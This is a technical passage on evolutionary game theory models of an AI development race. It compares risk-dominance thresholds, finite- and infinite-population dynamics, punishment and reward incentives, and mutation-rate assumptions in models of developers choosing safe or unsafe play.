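In the running example, the short formula gives a risk-dominance threshold of 0.778 and the full payoffs give 0.768. The second is lower mainly because a safe developer who loses the prize still earns 1.8 a round from the market. The exact condition for 100 developers gives 0.771, slightly above the full-payoff figure.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the risk of an AI disaster, but they can reverse the model's prediction. At p_r = 0.775, unsafe play is risk-dominant under the short formula, but in the exact calculation for AS and AU, with β = 0.1 and rare mutations, the population is all-safe about 99% of the time. Near the boundary, the full payoffs are therefore a better check on a simulation than the short formula.

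The error grows as the race gets longer. The next table lists the thresholds for different numbers of rounds, using the full payoffs and a large population. Everything else is as in the running example.

| W | Prize per round, B/W | All-safe earns more than all-unsafe | AS is risk-dominant over AU | CS is risk-dominant over AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
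| 10,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 | below 0 | 0.17 |

At 1,000 rounds, the prize per round is still two and a half times the market benefit, but the short formula already overstates the AS threshold by 0.09. From 1,000 rounds on, the threshold depends on b, c and p_fo as well as s. The first threshold stays at 0.33 only because the market payoffs of 1 and 1.5 happen to have the same ratio as the two speeds.

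The three zones also stop being well defined, because whether the race is a dilemma, and in which direction, depends on which safe strategy the modeller compares with AU. At 10,000 rounds, AS is risk-dominant exactly when all-safe is better for the developers, so there is no dilemma between AS and AU. For CS, the two conditions coincide only at about 20,000 rounds. Between those lengths, AS can beat AU where developers would earn more from unsafe play, and CS can lose to AU where they would earn more from safe play.

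### The late regime

When W is so large that only the market payoffs matter, all-safe earns more than all-unsafe if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b(1 − p_fo²)].

AS is risk-dominant over AU when

p_r > 1 − [b/2 − 2c + b(1 + s·p_fo)/(s + 1)] / [s·b(1 − p_fo)/(s + 1) + b(1 − p_fo²)/2].

The numerator adds up the one-round payoffs of SAFE against each move, and the denominator does the same for UNSAFE. For CS the condition is

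p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c) / [2b(1 − p_fo²)],

which is exactly half the first threshold. The chance of detection, which has almost no effect on the early regime, now matters a great deal.

| Chance of detection per round, p_fo | All-safe earns more than all-unsafe | AS is risk-dominant over AU | CS is risk-dominant over AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
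| 0.5 | 0.33 | below 0 | 0.17 |

With detection at 50%, AS is risk-dominant even if unsafe play carries no risk of disaster. A safe developer averages 1.8 a round against an unsafe one, while two unsafe developers earn at most 1.5 each.

The dilemma is therefore reversed. At p_r = 0.2, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each and two safe ones would earn 1 each, yet copying leads the population to play safe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote risk-taking in such cases, and that weaker monitoring would help. Without detection, unsafe play would be risk-dominant at the same risk, and developers would earn 1.6 each. Part of this gain comes from the monitoring rule, because nobody earns anything when both products are withdrawn. The recommendation also depends on measuring welfare by developers' earnings. If outsiders lost as much from disasters as developers do, the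 all-safe population would be better at p_r = 0.2, even with detection at 50%.

The reversed dilemma for CS arises because, as described earlier, the payoff matrix leaves out the disaster risk CS runs when it retaliates. In a long race between CS and AU, both are unsafe in nearly every round. If both also faced the same risk, they would earn the same from racing each other, and CS would be risk-dominant exactly when all-safe beats all-unsafe. The CS thresholds in the table would double, and CS would face no dilemma in either direction, though AS would still face one.

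Han and colleagues also tried a late race in which a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings too. Unsafe play became more common, because staying safe no longer protected a developer from an unsafe rival's disaster. They count this as a welfare improvement because it reduces the reversed dilemma.

### A small number of developers

All the thresholds so far assume a large population. For any population size Z, inserting the early-regime payoffs into the exact condition gives

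p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / [(3Z − 2)s].

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for 100 developers, 0.81 for 10 and 0.85 for five. For two developers it is 1, so safe play is never favoured.

Small populations are less favourable to safety because a developer can outperform its rivals by lowering their payoffs. If one of five safe developers switches to unsafe play at p_r = 0.7, its own payoff falls from 51 to 45.4. But the other four now each race against it a quarter of the time, and their average payoff falls further, to 38.7. The unsafe developer now has the highest payoff of the five, so the others tend to copy it. Among 100 developers, the same switch would leave the other 99 with an average of 50.5, so they would have little reason to copy it. At this level of risk, a lone unsafe developer does better than the others only in populations of nine or fewer.

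The standard replicator equation rules out this kind of spite, as *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) recounts, so the mean-field description omits it. Population size matters in a similar way in other games. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Under strong selection, spite was more common in populations of 10 and 20 than in one of 100.

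If only about five frontier companies compete and copy one another, the threshold would be nearer 0.85 than 0.78. This figure assumes that companies judge themselves against their rivals. A company that instead compared its own profits before and after switching to unsafe play would see them fall from 51 to 45.4 and return to safe play. The threshold is also a much less sharp boundary in a small population. At p_r = 0.8 and β = 0.1, unsafe play is favoured when Z = 5, but a lone unsafe developer is only about six times as likely to take over as a lone safe one. With 100 developers, the factor is about 10¹⁴ in favour of safe play.

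### More competitors in each race

The number of competitors in a single race, N, affects the threshold more than the population size, Z, does. The threshold comes from the earlier condition for races among N developers, which *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) also gives for large populations.

In the early regime, a safe developer wins something only if all N competitors are safe, and it then gets B/(NW) per round. Unsafe developers share the prize among themselves. If there are m of them, each gets (1 − p_r)sB/(mW). Adding this up for m from 1 to N gives (1 − p_r)(sB/W)·H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant when 1/N > (1 − p_r)·s·H_N, or

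p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

With two competitors, N·H_N is 3 and the formula is the same as before. With s = 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.88 for three competitors, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race. An all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one when the risk is above 0.33, regardless of the number of competitors, because both populations divide the prize among the same number of developers. With five competitors, the dilemma zone therefore extends from 0.33 to 0.94. Once safety is common, it sustains itself only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(Ns), which is 0.87 for five competitors.

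Population size and group size can be combined. For N competitors drawn from Z developers, the exact condition gives

p_r > 1 − (Z − N) / [N·s·(Z·H_N − 1)].

For races of five, this is 0.944 in a population of 100, 0.969 in a population of 10, and 1 if the population is only the five competitors. In that last case, every safe developer loses the prize whenever anyone is unsafe, while every unsafe developer has some chance of winning it, so unsafe developers always appear more successful. A handful of companies that all race one another and copy only one another are closer to this case than to the two-developer race with Z = 100 in the published figures. Under the model's assumptions, imitation alone would almost never lead such companies to choose safety.

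The late regime is harder to compare across group sizes. In the two-developer model, regulators detect each unsafe developer independently. In the N-developer version, Han and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that regulators detect either all the unsafe developers in a race or none. Setting N to 2 in the late-regime formulas therefore does not reproduce the two-developer results. With detection at 50%, all-safe beats all-unsafe when the risk p_r is above 0.33 in the two-developer model, but at any positive risk in the N-developer version.

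### Using the condition to design incentives

The risk-dominance condition is a sum of four payoffs, so it also shows which payoff a policy should change. In the early regime, UU adds s(1 − p_r) to the unsafe side and US adds twice as much. If unsafe developers won nothing from safe ones, US would be zero and the condition would become 1 > s(1 − p_r). All-safe earns more than all-unsafe under the same condition, so the dilemma zone would disappear.

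Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study a strategy, PS, that has this effect. A PS developer always plays SAFE, but after a rival's unsafe move it slows the rival down, which also slows its own progress somewhat. In practice, it might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share knowledge and collaborate. If punishment reduces both speeds by at least s, neither developer makes further progress, so the race never ends. The punisher pays c every round and the unsafe developer gets nothing. If we ignore the small cost c, PS is then risk-dominant over AU when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

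Weaker punishment has a smaller effect. If it slows both developers by an amount d smaller than s, the unsafe developer still wins, but at speed s − d. In a long race, the threshold is then about 1 − 1/(3s − 2d). At s = 1.5, reducing both speeds by 0.75 lowers it from 0.78 to 0.67. The 2021 paper states the condition in terms of the number of rounds in the race and claims that a shorter race makes it easier to satisfy. The algebra implies that a longer race makes it easier, because the unsafe developer's payoff per round is lower. The paper's advice to slow unsafe rivals as much as possible is still correct.

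The result covers only PS against AU. When AS is also present, safe developers who never punish earn as much as punishers while everyone is safe, so AS can replace PS by chance. AU can then invade AS, PS can replace AU, and the cycle repeats. Punishment makes unsafe play less common in the dilemma zone but does not eliminate it. A lone PS developer also earns less than the unsafe developers around it, so PS can initially spread only by chance.

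The assumptions about the race are just as important. Every punisher must see what its rival did in the last round, have the power to stop it, and be willing to give up its own chance of the prize. Each race has only two developers, so no third company can win while the other two have stopped. Because payoffs are averages per round, a punisher in a race that never ends loses only c a round, although it has given up a prize worth thousands of times as much.

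Punishment can also be too effective. Han and colleagues found that when punishers slow their rivals a great deal and lose little speed themselves, unsafe play becomes less common even in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more by playing unsafe. For example, if punishment reduces an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race and the prize, and PS is risk-dominant at every level of risk, including zero.

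They compared punishment with a strategy that rewards safe rivals by speeding them up. Rewards did not reduce unsafe play in the innovation zone, but they were usually less effective than punishment in the dilemma zone. A developer that rewards a rival loses some of its own speed, and developers who accept rewards without giving any always do better than those who give them. They therefore suggest rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when regulators can establish early that it is high.

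A regulator using the zones would need to know p_r and s before the technology exists. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to avoid this requirement. In their model, two developers can agree before a race to play SAFE, and only those who break the agreement are punished. Anyone who declines may develop unsafely without penalty, but most of the safe strategies also play UNSAFE against a rival who has not committed. Unsafe play survived in the innovation zone, and safety improved in the dilemma zone compared with punishment alone. The regulator no longer has to estimate the risk, but someone must still be able to detect broken commitments and slow down the developers who break them.

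## What does the infinite-population view show that the long-run average hides?

At p_r = 0.8 in the running example, a population with rare mutations spends almost all of its time in the all-safe state over an unlimited run. This long-run average is the same wherever the population starts, but in the infinite-population (mean-field) description the outcome can depend on the starting point.

### Tipping points and basins of attraction

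With only AS and AU, the replicator equation for the share x of safe developers is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[x(SS − US) − (1 − x)(UU − SU)].

The square bracket is the payoff advantage of AS over AU. The share stops changing when everyone is unsafe (x = 0), when everyone is safe (x = 1), or when the bracket is zero, which happens at

x* = (UU − SU) / [(SS − US) + (UU − SU)].

If SS > US and UU > SU, each strategy earns more than the other when it is common. Both uniform populations are then stable, and x* is a tipping point: a population whose safe share is above x* becomes entirely safe, and one whose safe share is below x* becomes entirely unsafe. If both inequalities are reversed, each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, and x* is a stable mixture. Otherwise one strategy always earns more and takes over from any mixed start. The running example has a tipping point when p_r is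 between 0.66 and 0.98.

The risk-dominance condition for a large population, SS + SU > US + UU, is equivalent to SS − US > UU − SU. When both uniform populations are stable, this is the same as x* < 1/2. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant exactly when the safe state has the larger basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which the population moves towards that state). An even split lies in the larger basin, so a simulation that starts there will usually agree with the formula.

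The next table shows how often the infinite-population prediction holds for 100 developers and β = 0.1. The third column gives the chance that AS takes over when the population starts evenly split and there is no mutation. The last column assumes rare mutations.

| p_r | Tipping point (share of safe developers) | AS takes over from a 50–50 start | Share of an unlimited run spent all-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
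| 0.70 | 79% | almost never | almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 9% | almost 0% |
| 0.775 | 48% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 39% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 14% | almost always | almost 100% |

Near the threshold, the long-run average is much more lopsided than the outcomes of individual runs. At p_r = 0.775, two in five runs that start from an even split end with everyone unsafe, although the population would be safe 99% of the time in the very long run. Both figures are correct, though a modeller might suspect a bug.

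### Why an unsafe population stays unsafe

The starting point matters even more at p_r = 0.8, where safe play is clearly risk-dominant.

| Safe developers at the start, out of 100 | Chance that AS takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 20 | 0.007% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 47% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 60 | 99.99% |

The chance passes one half at about 40 safe developers, close to the tipping point of 39%. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, found the same match in the Moran process, where a large population that starts at the tipping point is equally likely to end up in either uniform state.

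A lone safe developer has to get past about 39 unfavourable steps. With one safe developer, the next change is about four times as likely to be a loss as a gain. With 30, a loss is still 1.4 times as likely. Multiplying these odds from one safe developer up to the tipping point gives about 10¹² to 1 against. The natural logarithm of that product, 27.6, is the height of the barrier between the unsafe state and the safe one. In a large population, the height is approximately

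βZ · (UU − SU) · x*/2,

which gives 26.6 here. The expression is the area of a triangle whose height is the initial disadvantage of AS and whose base is the distance to the tipping point, multiplied by βZ.

The barrier from all-safe to all-unsafe has a height of 60.3. Risk dominance depends on the difference between the two barriers, 32.7, which is the logarithm of the 10¹⁴ ratio between the fixation probabilities. The time needed to leave the unsafe state depends on the height of its own barrier, which the ratio alone does not determine.

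On average, about 13 trillion safe newcomers would have to arrive, one at a time, before one took over. If every developer reconsidered its strategy once a day, and one reconsideration in 10,000 were a random experiment, the wait would be trillions of years. By contrast, under the mean-field equation for the Fermi rule, a population goes from an even split to 99% safe in the time each developer takes to reconsider about eight times. Physicists call a state like the unsafe one metastable, meaning that the population eventually leaves it, but only after a time far longer than any other timescale in the process.

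This is easy to miss in the usual diagrams of these models. Han and colleagues draw arrows between uniform populations only in the more likely direction. At p_r = 0.8, such a diagram would have an arrow from AU to AS, although an AS newcomer has almost no chance of taking over an AU population.

The stationary distribution and the mean-field equation differ because they take two limits in opposite orders. The stationary distribution fixes the population at 100 and takes time to infinity, so even an event with a probability of 10⁻¹³ happens infinitely often. The mean-field equation takes the population to infinity first, which makes the barrier infinitely high, so a population that starts below the tipping point never crosses it. For any practical length of time, the mean-field equation better predicts how a population of 100 that starts out unsafe will behave.

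The infinite-population view is less accurate for a small industry. The height of the barrier is roughly proportional to βZ, the selection strength times the population size, so the number of safe newcomers needed grows exponentially with the population. With β = 0.1, about 190 are needed on average for 10 developers, and more than 10¹¹⁷ for 1,000 developers. Weaker selection also lowers the barrier. With 100 developers and β = 0.001, only about 110 newcomers are needed. Whether an unsafe industry is trapped therefore depends on β and Z as well as on the risk of disaster.

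### From the finite population to the equation

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the mean-field description from the finite process. They began with the master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible number of A players from one step to the next. They then replaced the number of A players with their share x, and counted time so that one unit contains as many steps as there are players. In a large population, one step changes x very little, so they could expand the equation in powers of 1/Z and keep only the largest terms. The result is equivalent to an equation for a single population with random noise:

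dx/dt = [T⁺(x) − T⁻(x)] + √{[T⁺(x) + T⁻(x)]/Z} · ξ(t).

Here T⁺ and T⁻ are again the probabilities of a step up and a step down, and ξ is noise that is independent of its earlier values. The first term is the trend. The second term shrinks as 1/√Z and vanishes in an infinite population, which leaves the mean-field equation.

Under the Fermi rule, the trend is the right-hand side of the mean-field equation given earlier, and the size of the noise is √[x(1 − x)/Z]. At p_r = 0.8 and an even split, the trend raises the safe share by about 4.5 percentage points per unit of time, in which each developer reconsiders once on average. Over the same time, noise typically moves the share by 5 points with 100 developers and by half a point with 10,000. Most runs with 100 developers still end up safe because the trend accumulates while random movements partly cancel, but the early part of a single run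 can look quite unlike the mean-field curve.

To test the approximation, Traulsen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma a million times. The average share of defectors approached the replicator solution as the population grew, with an error proportional to 1/Z. In another game, played between two populations, a small amount of noise changes the outcome completely. Each strategy's success depends on what the other population does, so the advantage keeps rotating. The standard replicator equation gives cycles that repeat forever, but under a copying rule based on payoff comparisons, every finite population they simulated spiralled outwards, towards the loss of a strategy.

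Under the Moran process, the same game had a critical population size. Populations below this size spiralled outwards, while those above it moved inwards to a stable mixture. Noise therefore has its largest effects where the trend is weak or cyclical, and population size alone does not determine whether the mean-field equation is a good approximation.

### When safe and unsafe developers coexist

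In the late regime, the mean-field equation can give a lasting mixture of safe and unsafe developers. If only the market payoffs matter, detection is at 50% and p_r = 0.1, then SS = 1, SU = 1.8, US = 1.08 and UU = 1.35. A lone unsafe developer earns slightly more than the safe developers around it, because disaster is unlikely. A lone safe developer also earns more than the unsafe ones around it, because it has the whole market whenever regulators catch its rival. The advantage of AS is 0.45 − 0.53x, where x is the share of safe developers, and it falls to zero at x = 0.85. From any mixed start, the population therefore settles at about 85% safe and 15% unsafe.

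The developers earn 1.12 each in this mixture, more than the 1 they would earn if all were safe but less than the 1.35 if all were unsafe. The mixture exists whenever p_r is below 0.17, and its safe share rises from 60% at zero risk to 100% at 0.17. AS is risk-dominant over this whole range, so a reader relying on the risk-dominance condition would miss that some developers would keep cutting corners.

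The small-mutation limit cannot represent the mixture because it keeps only the uniform populations. Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof proved that the full stationary distribution converges to a distribution over these populations as the mutation rate approaches zero, a theorem cited in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018). In this example, with 100 developers and β = 0.1, a lone AS developer has a 3.3% chance of taking over and a lone AU developer has a 0.5% chance. In this limit, the population is therefore all-safe 87% of the time and all-unsafe 13% of the time.

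The mean-field average of 85% and the small-mutation average of 87% are close only by coincidence. The mean-field mixture stays at 85% safe for any positive β, but the small-mutation population is safe 55% of the time with β = 0.01 and practically all the time with β = 1. Even where the averages match, they describe different industries. The mean-field mixture always has a minority of unsafe developers, while in the small-mutation calculation everyone is safe for long periods and then everyone is unsafe.

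Neither description fits a simulation of 100 developers with β = 0.1 and a moderate mutation rate. Payoffs here differ by less than half a point, so selection is weak. Random fluctuations in the share of safe developers would typically be 43 percentage points if that share could move beyond 0% and 100%, so the population would repeatedly become all safe or all unsafe. With 10,000 developers, the typical fluctuation is about four points, and the mixture would be clearly visible.

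In *Fixation in Large Populations*, Chalub and Souza (2014) worked out which strategy remains when a finite population without mutation eventually loses a stable mixture. Under their one-half law, when selection is weak and the population is large, the strategy that makes up more than half of the mixture almost always takes over, unless the mixture is very close to an even split. Here that strategy is AS, so with 10,000 developers and sufficiently rare mutations, the long-run average is practically 100% safe, while in the mean-field equation 15% of developers stay unsafe forever.

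Which of the two is accurate depends on the mutation rate. The small-mutation limit is accurate only if the mixture breaks down before a developer next tries a strategy that has died out. The mixture's lifetime grows exponentially with the population, because the barrier to losing the last unsafe developers rises in proportion to it, from about 6 with 10,000 developers to about 60 with 100,000. In a large industry, even very rare experiments would be enough to maintain the mixture.

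Chalub and Souza also warn that the one-half law can fail under stronger selection. Some copying rules and payoffs produce a mixture that consists almost entirely of one strategy, yet that strategy almost certainly dies out. This cannot happen in the two-developer race under the Fermi rule, because the payoff difference is linear in x and β only multiplies it.

### Users, developers and regulators

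Models with several populations have more room for such disagreements. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who trust AI or avoid it, developers who build safe or unsafe systems, and regulators who enforce the rules or cut corners. Members of each group copy the most successful members of that group. The preprint analyses infinite populations and, in a separate section, reports long-run averages for three populations of 100. The journal version (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preprint's two proposed remedies: rewarding regulators who do a good job, and letting users base their trust on how well regulators perform.

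When regulators receive a reward for catching unsafe developers, the infinite-population result depends on the starting conditions. In some of the preprint's examples, all users come to trust AI while developers and regulators cycle between strategies. Unsafe development makes enforcement profitable, and enforcement makes safe development profitable. Regulators then save money by no longer enforcing, so unsafe development returns. In other examples, users never adopt AI, and developers have no reason to be safe and regulators have no reason to enforce.

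When unsafe AI harms its users, the long-run averages for finite populations include only the second outcome, but the preprint's equations also allow the cycle. With the parameters of its infinite-population examples, two thirds of developers are safe on average over a cycle, so users benefit on average from trusting AI as long as an unsafe system harms them less than twice as much as a safe one benefits them. The small-mutation limit replaces this cycle with jumps between uniform populations. In one of these populations, users trust AI, developers are unsafe and there is no enforcement, so users gain by giving up AI. Once all users have given it up, no group gains by changing back.

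The cycle may be less durable than the preprint suggests. Alalawi and colleagues describe it as a stable limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths approach. But once every user trusts AI, the two remaining equations have a conserved quantity, so the size of the loop depends on the starting point and the system does not return to its earlier loop after a disturbance. The rotating game that Traulsen and colleagues studied has the same structure. If its finite-population behaviour carries over, noise would gradually widen the cycle until all developers or all regulators did the same thing.

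Noise can also help. In the version where users trust AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, and enforcement is cheap, the finite populations mostly reach trust, enforcement and safety, whatever the reward for regulators. The preprint omits the stability analysis of this version for infinite populations, but its equations imply that a population can stay stuck permanently after a bad start. With few trusting users, enforcement is unprofitable and disappears. Users who would trust a good regulator then earn nothing, the same as users who avoid AI, so their share stops changing.

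If the reward for punishing a developer just covers the regulator's cost, enforcement is worthwhile only when more than one in eight users is willing to trust. An infinite population below that threshold stays below it. In a finite population, the share of willing users can drift above the threshold by chance, because their strategy has no payoff disadvantage while no regulator enforces. The long-run average includes the effect of this drift but doesn't show how long it takes.

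*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trap in a model of users who decide how closely to monitor developers. Safe, widely adopted AI is stable if the fine for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. But if unsafe AI harms users, a state in which developers are unsafe and nobody adopts AI is also stable, however large the fine. A developer without users pays no fine in this model, so raising the fine gives it no reason to change. In the finite-population averages, safe developers and adopting users gradually take over as fines increase. A regulator who relied on those averages could overestimate what fines would achieve in a market that users had already abandoned.

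Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learn by trial and error. When these learners tried a random strategy 10% of the time, 56% of developers remained safe even at the highest monitoring cost tested. With faster learning and only 0.1% random choices, all developers were unsafe at half that cost. Bashir and colleagues attribute the greater resilience to a lasting mixture of user strategies, including some users who still check. The small-mutation limit rules out such a mixture. The simulations are consistent with this explanation, but they do not separate the effect of mutation from that of the learning rule, since these learners rely on their own experience instead of copying others.

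## How sensitive are the results to copying noise, mutation and the choice of strategies?

Antal and colleagues proved that, with two strategies, the risk-dominance condition determines which one is more common on average at any selection intensity and any mutation rate. Selection intensity and mutation rate affect only how much more common it is. With three or more strategies, they can also change the ranking.

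### Copying noise

When mutations are rare, the odds of finding the population all-safe instead of all-unsafe equal the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. For a large population, the exponential derived earlier simplifies to

odds of safe play ≈ exp[(βZ/2)·(SS + SU − US − UU)].

The exponent is proportional to the product of the selection intensity β, the population size and the scale of the payoffs, so doubling any one of them squares the odds. Stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars without changing β would multiply the exponent by 100.

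Payoffs per round shrink as the race gets longer, but Han and colleagues keep β = 0.1 and Z = 100 in their main figures for races of every length, so copying is noisier in longer races. In the early regime at p_r = 0.6, the exponent is −193 and safe play practically never occurs. In a very long race without detection at p_r = 0.5, the payoffs are SS = 1, SU = 0.6, US = 1.2 and UU = 1. The exponent is −3, and the population is safe about 5% of the time. Unsafe play is risk-dominant in both cases. To make the early race as noisy as the late one, β would have to fall to about 0.0016.

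The next table shows how much the disaster risk must rise for the safe share to go from 10% to 90% when AS and AU are the only strategies, there are 100 developers and mutations are rare.

| β | Early regime (running example) | Late regime without detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | p_r from 0.58 to 0.97 | safe share stays between 46% and 52% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 to 0.79 | safe share stays between 20% and 69% |
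| 0.1 | 0.769 to 0.773 | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.7709 to 0.7713 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

At β = 0.1, a change of less than half a percentage point in the risk reverses the outcome of the early race, while the outcome of the late race changes gradually over 20 percentage points. A figure that varies the length of the race at a fixed β therefore shows the combined effect of changing incentives and noisier copying.

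Han and colleagues repeated their early-regime calculations with β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and their late-regime calculations with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They found the same general pattern each time. With only AS and AU, the pattern had to stay the same, because β does not move the boundary in the exact formula. Varying β can still reveal a programming error, and it shows how sharp the boundary is. The check is more informative when CS is included. All of these calculations assume rare mutations, so they do not test that assumption.

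In their later model of voluntary safety commitments, Han and colleagues use β = 1 and report that the results also hold at 0.1 and 10. These are early races, in which copying is already close to deterministic at β = 0.1, so the check covers strong selection but not the range in which noise would matter. The model itself does not determine the right value of β, although researchers have fitted β and μ to people's choices in experiments.

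Noise also affects the policy advice. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone, but add that encouraging the prevailing behaviour could help in the other zones if developers are not yet imitating success closely. For example, at p_r = 0.9, well inside the compliance zone, a population of AS and AU with β = 0.001 is still unsafe 19% of the time.

### How rare must mutations be?

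*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proves the theorem behind the small-mutation limit. The theorem applies when, without mutation, a uniform population stays uniform and every mixed population eventually becomes uniform. In the limiting Markov chain, the probability of each move between uniform populations is the probability that the mutant appears times the probability that it takes over. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof and extends the theorem to a wider class of imitation processes.

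If mutations occur at a small rate μ, the population spends a share of its time proportional to μ in mixtures of two strategies, and a much smaller share in mixtures of three or more. The dynamics of mixtures of three or more strategies therefore don't affect the limit as μ approaches zero, but the relative frequency of different mutations and the population size do.

Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate the effects of population size and unequal rates of experimentation with a game in which each of three strategies is the best reply to itself. In a population of 10, the first strategy prevails 72% of the time. In a population of 50, the third prevails 92% of the time. If players of the second strategy experiment a hundred times less often than the others, its share rises from 6% to 87% in the population of 10 but stays below 1% in the population of 50.

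*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) derives a usable mutation rate, which a limit theorem does not give, for two strategies under the Fermi rule. It measures the approximation error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate long-run probabilities. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unless the two strategies coexist, a mutation rate of the order of 1/(Z ln Z) is low enough to keep this error small.

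For 100 developers, 1/(Z ln Z) is about 0.002, but if two strategies always earn the same, mutation must be much rarer than this for the population to be uniform nearly all the time. If one update in 10,000 is a random experiment, the population is mixed 5% of the time. This rises to 39% at one in 1,000 and 98% at one in 100. When a neutral newcomer does take over by drift, it needs about 19,800 updates on average, which leaves plenty of time for further experiments.

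For neutral strategies, Wu and colleagues derive an explicit bound that guarantees an error below 1% if at most one update in about 400,000 is a switch to the other strategy. An exact calculation shows that one in 100,000 is enough. Either rate is very low for companies that review their policies a few times a year.

The total variation distance can also make the approximation look worse than it is. It counts a population with one AS developer and 99 AU developers as entirely different from an all-AU one. In the running example at p_r = 0.6, with 1% of updates random, at least one developer is safe about 42% of the time, but the average share of AS is only 0.6%. A modeller who wanted the average would therefore lose little accuracy by using the limit.

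Coexistence is the difficult case because mixtures last so long. Wu and colleagues show that the mutation rate must then be below the order of e^(−Z)/√Z. Taken literally, that would be about 10⁻⁴⁴ for 100 developers, but they set β to 1 and leave out the constant in the exponent. They also note that if Zβ is of order 1, the bound 1/(Z ln Z) applies to every game, including those with coexistence.

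The late-regime mixture of 85% safe developers, described above, shows both situations. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, selection is so weak that the mixture lasts hardly longer than a neutral one, and the small-mutation limit requires about the same mutation rate as for neutral strategies. With 10,000 developers, keeping the population uniform 99% of the time requires at most a few random experiments per billion updates, compared with one per 10 million for a neutral pair. With 100,000 developers, the rate would have to be below about 10⁻³², which makes the limit useless in practice.

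For games with more strategies, Wu and colleagues only speculate that the looser requirement holds if no mixture is stable.

### Why pairwise conditions are not enough

When mutations are rare, every takeover involves two strategies, but ranking strategies by comparing them in pairs can still give the wrong order. *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example. Cooperators earn 10 against each other and 1 against defectors, who earn 11 against cooperators and 2 against each other. With only these two strategies, defectors are more common at any mutation rate. The third strategy is loners, who do not take part and always earn 0, as does anyone who meets them. Although loners do worse than both of the others, adding them makes cooperators the most common strategy when selection is weak and mutations are rare. Cooperators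 replace loners much more easily than defectors do, and this more than makes up for their losses to defectors.

Antal and colleagues derive a general condition for n strategies in a large population under weak selection. Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. For each strategy k, they calculate two quantities:

L_k = (1/n) Σᵢ (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

H_k = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (a_kj − a_ij).

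Each term of L_k is the margin by which k passes or fails the risk-dominance test against one rival, so L_k is an average over rivals in which a large margin can outweigh several small ones. H_k is the payoff of k minus the population average when all strategies are equally common. Strategy k has an average share above 1/n, the share it would have without selection, if

L_k + θH_k > 0,

where θ is a scaled mutation rate. The strategy with the larger value of L_k + θH_k is also the more common of any two. For rare mutations only L_k matters, and for frequent ones only H_k. In the example with loners, cooperators lead while θ is below 2, and defectors lead above it.

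In the Moran and pairwise comparison processes that Antal and colleagues study, θ is Zμ, but under the copying rule used for the race it is 2Zμ. In their version of pairwise comparison, one of the two players always adopts the other's strategy. In the race, a developer that looks at a rival keeps its own strategy about half the time, so copying is half as fast and the same mutation rate has twice the effect. If a simulation of the race is set up using θ = Zμ, the changes in ranking will appear at the wrong mutation rate.

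The average share of strategy k is approximately

(1/n)·[1 + βZ(1 − μ)(L_k + θH_k) / ((1 + θ)(2 + θ))].

Antal and colleagues tested the formula on a game in which changing the mutation rate alone produces six different orderings of the three strategies' shares and the neutral share of one third. Simulations with only 30 players agreed closely with the formula.

For AS, AU and CS in the early regime, the condition has a simple form. If only the prize counts, AS and CS earn the same, and unsafe play falls below its neutral share of one third when

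p_r > 1 − (3 + 2θ) / [(9 + 5θ)s].

For rare mutations, the threshold is the familiar 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 at s = 1.5. With 100 developers and 1% of updates being random, θ is 2 and the threshold is 0.75. For large θ, it approaches 0.73. Frequent mutation keeps the three strategies about equally common, so about two thirds of developers are safe. Compared with an even split between safe and unsafe developers, this raises a safe developer's average payoff by a third and an unsafe developer's by a ninth.

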